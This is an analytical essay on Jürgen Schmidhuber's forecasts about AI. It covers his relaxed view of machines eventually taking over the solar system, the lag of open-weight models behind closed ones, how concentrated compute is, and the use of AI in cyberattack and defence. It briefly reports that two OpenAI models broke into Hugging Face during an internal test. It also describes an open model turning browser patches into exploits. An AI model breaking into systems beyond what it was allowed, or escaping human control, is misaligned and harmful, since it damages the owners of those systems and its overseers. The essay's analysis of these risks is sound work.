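A reader of the 2011 interview noticed another difficulty. Schmidhuber seemed to believe both that an AI could become vastly superhuman in hours or days and that no single AI would take over. Another reader replied that this depended on how fast the jump was, since the world is large and an AI without machinery of its own could run into practical obstacles. That seems right, but then Schmidhuber's ecology of competing AIs depends on a fairly slow start, and he had called a fast one likely.

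At the 2024 event, an audience member asked whether people might lose control of a self-aware AI. Schmidhuber said his message was not exactly reassuring, but that he saw little reason to worry. He said no more about control and went on to explain at length how an agent that models the world will come to model itself, and so become self-aware in a simple sense. He thinks some of his own systems have been self-aware in this sense since 1991.

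### Whether people should mind

Hinton also thinks humans may not last. At the EmTech Digital conference in May 2023, he called it quite conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". His and Schmidhuber's forecasts are closer than the headlines suggested, and the two differ partly on whether such a future is acceptable. Hinton treats it as a disaster to prevent, while Schmidhuber told the audience in Lausanne to be content with a small role in a larger scheme and has compared the rise of AI to the origin of life.

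No experiment could settle this disagreement. Someone who cares most about the growth of intelligence in the universe can count capable successors as a success even if humans dwindle, but someone who cares about particular people, such as their own children, can't. Schmidhuber does not want people to die out, and he expects them to keep happily inventing what he calls luxury jobs, which mostly involve dealing with other people. But existential risks include more than extinction. If people survived only because more powerful beings had no use for their land, they might well have lost most of their prospects for good.

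Even someone who shares Schmidhuber's cosmic ambitions has reason to worry about the goals of the first superhuman AIs. A galaxy full of devices encrypting zeros would be dull, without the growing complexity for which he asked his listeners to step aside. But he would have difficulty calling that outcome bad, because he wrote in 2011 that the survivors would decide in hindsight which values were good.

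### The reception in 2023

Most press coverage focused on Schmidhuber's reassurance about the near term. Fox News repeated the Guardian interview alongside Hinton's warning that the risk was existential and close. It reported Schmidhuber's view that AI would exceed human intelligence and benefit the people who used it, but left out his expectation that such AI would have no interest in people, which the Guardian had put directly under its headline.

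The technology journalist Casey Newton took the disagreement more seriously. In Platformer's *Why I'm having trouble covering AI*, published within days of the Guardian interview, he treated Hinton and Schmidhuber as the two ends of expert opinion and asked what each view would mean for his own work. A reporter could reasonably write about new products and how people used them if Schmidhuber was right, but should mention the danger in every story, however harmless the product, if Hinton was. Newton did not choose between them, but he pointed out, without giving a count, that more AI researchers were in Hinton's camp. He also changed his newsletter's statement of beliefs to say that AI poses "serious and potentially existential risks".

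More than 1,300 people took a position similar to Schmidhuber's in July 2023, when they signed an open letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing. The letter called AI a force for good and denied that it was an existential threat. The signatories wanted professional standards and regulation, and their letter did not include Schmidhuber's prediction that machines would take over the solar system.

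People rejected the extinction warnings for different reasons. Some thought superhuman AI was a long way off. Others expected it sooner but believed its makers would keep it under control, and a few were willing to see machines take humanity's place. LeCun gave the first two reasons. He thought chatbots were far from human intelligence and that engineers could build later systems to obey. Schmidhuber expected superhuman AI within decades and doubted that anyone could guarantee its goals, so he could not rely on either reason. His confidence depended on AIs leaving people alone and on his willingness to accept that people would no longer matter most.

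## Whether open-source competition has spread control of AI

Schmidhuber expected open-source AI to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. For that to happen, open models have to stay close to frontier models, and computing has to become so cheap that small machines can do what large data centres do now. This cheap access has to make people independent of the companies that build the best systems. Defenders who use AI also have to keep up with attackers, who can download open models too. By December 2026 the price of using AI had fallen faster than his forecasts required, but a few companies still owned the strongest models and the largest data centres.

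### The $500 billion data centre

By the end of May 2025, Schmidhuber had forecast that a $500 billion data centre would lose nine tenths of its value every five years. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he concluded from this that "AI will not be controlled by a few big AI utilities". The forecast implies a fall of about 37% a year, which halves the value roughly every eighteen months.

He takes this rate from the history of computing. In July 2024, as head of KAUST's AI initiative, he told the Chinese technology outlet Jazzyear that computing had become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, when Konrad Zuse, working in Berlin, completed the first working general-purpose computer. In an earlier talk reported by ITWeb, he used the same trend to predict that everyone everywhere would have access to AI.

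It is too early to check a five-year forecast made in 2025, but old data centres may well lose their value that quickly. In heise online's *IBM CEO Considers Current AI Frenzy Unsustainable*, IBM's head, Arvind Krishna, puts the cost of filling a one-gigawatt data centre at about $80 billion and says that its owner has to replace all the equipment after five years. He was arguing that companies were spending far more than they could expect to earn back. If he is right about the equipment, a five-year-old data centre might be worth even less than a tenth of its original price. But to stay at the frontier, its owner would then have to buy a new one, which few organisations can afford.

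The price of using AI has fallen faster than Schmidhuber forecast the price of computing would fall. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that the price per token (a short piece of text) at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though much faster for some tasks than for others. The best evidence for Schmidhuber's claim about small machines is Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the true lag may be longer.

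This evidence is about running a finished model, however. Training one takes far more computing, and the owner of a data centre can run many thousands of copies at once. The largest open models are also too big for a gaming card. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte per parameter, holding the model would take 1,400 gigabytes, or 44 cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 will therefore rent somebody else's machines. When a user posted Schmidhuber's forecast on a web forum, another replied that small computers had once replaced mainframes too, but that corporations had regained their power through the cloud.

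Falling prices do not by themselves narrow the gap in computing power between rich and poor. Suppose a company spends $500 billion on computing and a small country spends $5 billion. If the price falls tenfold and both spend the same amount again, each gets ten times as much computing, but the company still gets a hundred times as much as the country.

The biggest spenders have also raised their budgets. The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At that rate it would grow about 380-fold in five years, while Schmidhuber's trend would make computing only ten times cheaper. The largest data centre would then cost about 38 times as much as today's. If today's cost $500 billion, the future one would cost $19 trillion, so the growth must slow at some point. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has mentioned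 $5 trillion as a possible sum to follow the $500 billion Stargate project, Data Center Dynamics reports. He was only speculating, and investors were then set to put $45 billion into Stargate.

The gap matters more for some uses of AI than for others. A doctor who uses last year's best model to read scans loses nothing when a better one appears. But being a year behind could be decisive in hacking or war, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Schmidhuber's forecast is a good reason to expect AI to be useful to nearly everyone, but a much weaker reason to expect that nobody will dominate.

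### How far behind open models are

Open models are now good enough for a lot of commercial work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Europe and the United States have also produced large open models. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

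Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, an open-weight model pitched as an American alternative to the Chinese ones. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. If a computer can check the answers, a user could let Ergo try each task twice, for a fifth of what Opus costs. Ergo would then succeed at least once on about 88% of the tasks (1 − 0.35²) if the attempts were independent, but the real figure would be lower because a task that is too hard for Ergo the first time will usually be too hard the second time. The result shows that open models can offer good value on routine programming, but not that small competitors can build them, since Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world.

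Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. It rises to six months if an open model counts as having caught up only when its score is higher. The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI separately estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points represents nearly seven months of progress.

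The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and because the index leaves out models that companies have not released. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Open models have kept up fairly well, but they have not been closing the gap.

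Open-source developers have competed with much less computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Poorer developers can make up some of the difference with more efficient methods, but richer ones also hire strong researchers and can read whatever the others publish. Poorer developers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is often called distillation. When DeepSeek's researchers distilled R1 into a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the smaller model solved 92.8% of the problems on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but scored only 49.1% on a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.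 Distillation also requires that somebody else has built a stronger model and lets people use it.

Schmidhuber would probably object that this treats progress as a matter of scale. He told Jazzyear that a person with a good idea could still revolutionise AI research without enormous resources, and that enlarging today's language models had little to do with building machines that learn as babies do. His own experience gives this view some support, since he developed LSTM in small academic laboratories. But the best-known advances behind today's language models, such as the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Large companies could also adopt a small laboratory's breakthrough, unless it was kept secret, and apply it with far more computing power.

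The supply of open models also depends on a few companies continuing to give them away. The Google memo of 2023 relied on the example of Meta's LLaMA, and in July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay calling open-source AI "the path forward". By April 2026 Meta had released its new model, Muse Spark, without the weights, though it reportedly planned open versions eventually. Baidu made the opposite change and opened a model after DeepSeek's success. A company that is behind has good reason to release its weights, since this attracts users and pushes down the leaders' prices, but if it catches up, it has more to gain from charging for access.

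### Who controls the strongest models

Open models have gained users. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) cites a study by the investment firm a16z and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The study found that open models' share of the tokens processed through OpenRouter rose from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. This shows what developers choose when switching is easy, but it doesn't cover the whole market, because most people who use Claude, for example, do not go through OpenRouter.

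Open models are popular but not in the lead. The top two models on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are both closed. The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models make existing tasks much cheaper while closed models keep moving on to more valuable ones, so open models are always catching up.

Companies can also withhold their best models from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at hacking. On 9 June the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The restriction lasted about two months in its strictest form. There were good safety reasons for it, but it also meant that a single company decided who could use a powerful technology first.

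The cost of competing at this level has risen steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its securities filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at $17 billion a quarter, so Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing fast. The commitments reflect what a leading company thinks it will need, but the spending may not buy a lasting lead, and cheaper competitors will benefit if it turns out to be a mistake. Across the industry, technology companies are putting about $700 billion into data centres, according to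 Fortune (2026).

Chinese companies make most of the best open models, so their access to computing affects everyone who relies on such models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Huawei site's computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and its cost at $6.4 billion. These two sites don't show how the countries compare overall, and Chinese developers have also rented computing abroad. But China will find it hard to catch up soon by making its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times as much of the necessary memory as it could get in China.

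The United States has now made it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule is too new for anyone to measure its effect, but it shows that one government can slow the supply of open models to the whole world. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that open release puts AI beyond anyone's control.

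No single company dominates AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete hard, and their customers can threaten to switch to an open model that is some months behind, which limits prices. That is a success for openness. But three is still a small number, and Altman himself fears that a handful of companies or people will end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in...* (2026). Linux, the free operating system, gives another reason for caution. Volunteers built much of it in the hope of making technology more democratic, and it spread almost everywhere. *AI as commons* points out that the largest technology companies then built their businesses on it.

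A lag of a few months could also matter more in the future. Companies that own the best models can use them to speed up research, and if progress accelerates, an open model four months behind will have a larger gap in ability than it does today. Bengio fears an extreme version of this, in which one system suddenly pulls ahead of all others.

### Attack and defence with AI

Computer security is the first large test of Schmidhuber's argument that good tools will counter bad actors. More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Many of these flaws had probably been there for years, so the increase does not mean that software has become worse. A program's owner can fix a flaw only after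 somebody has found it.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, they exploited fewer than 700 flaws in 2025 and about 1,400 in 2026, so the number has roughly doubled. Both figures may be too low, since victims do not notice every attack. The 2026 figure may also rise as attackers begin to exploit flaws that researchers recorded in the autumn.

Defenders have found it much easier to discover flaws than to repair them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. The ledger may miss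 some repairs, and the count gives little indication of how dangerous the remaining flaws are. Still, somebody has to check each report, write a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing else. A volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings has no staff for this work, unlike Microsoft, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, according to Krebs on Security.

A security fix can help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. In October 2026, researchers used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The attacks required only one click from the user. The experiment did not measure how many criminals are doing the same, but a cost of $1,000 would deter few of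 them.

Open models are somewhat behind closed ones at hacking, as they are at other tasks. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in its earlier tests. CAISI, an American government body that tests AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models. By October, Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months, using different tests.

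Schmidhuber's two hopes conflict here. A short lag between closed and open models spreads control of AI, but it also shortens the head start of defenders who have access to the best closed models. AISI warned about this loss of time, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The head start could be valuable, because Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws, since Glasswing's participants had also spent far more money looking for them.

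But a head start helps only those who get one, and ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models that are best at hacking. It adds that nobody drawing up such a list can know who will be attacked next. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, which is the kind of case Schmidhuber had in mind. Its head, Clem Delangue, said that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replied in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A hospital can download the same model for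 free, but unlike Hugging Face it may not have AI engineers who know how to use it, and it cannot easily switch off its machines to install the repairs.
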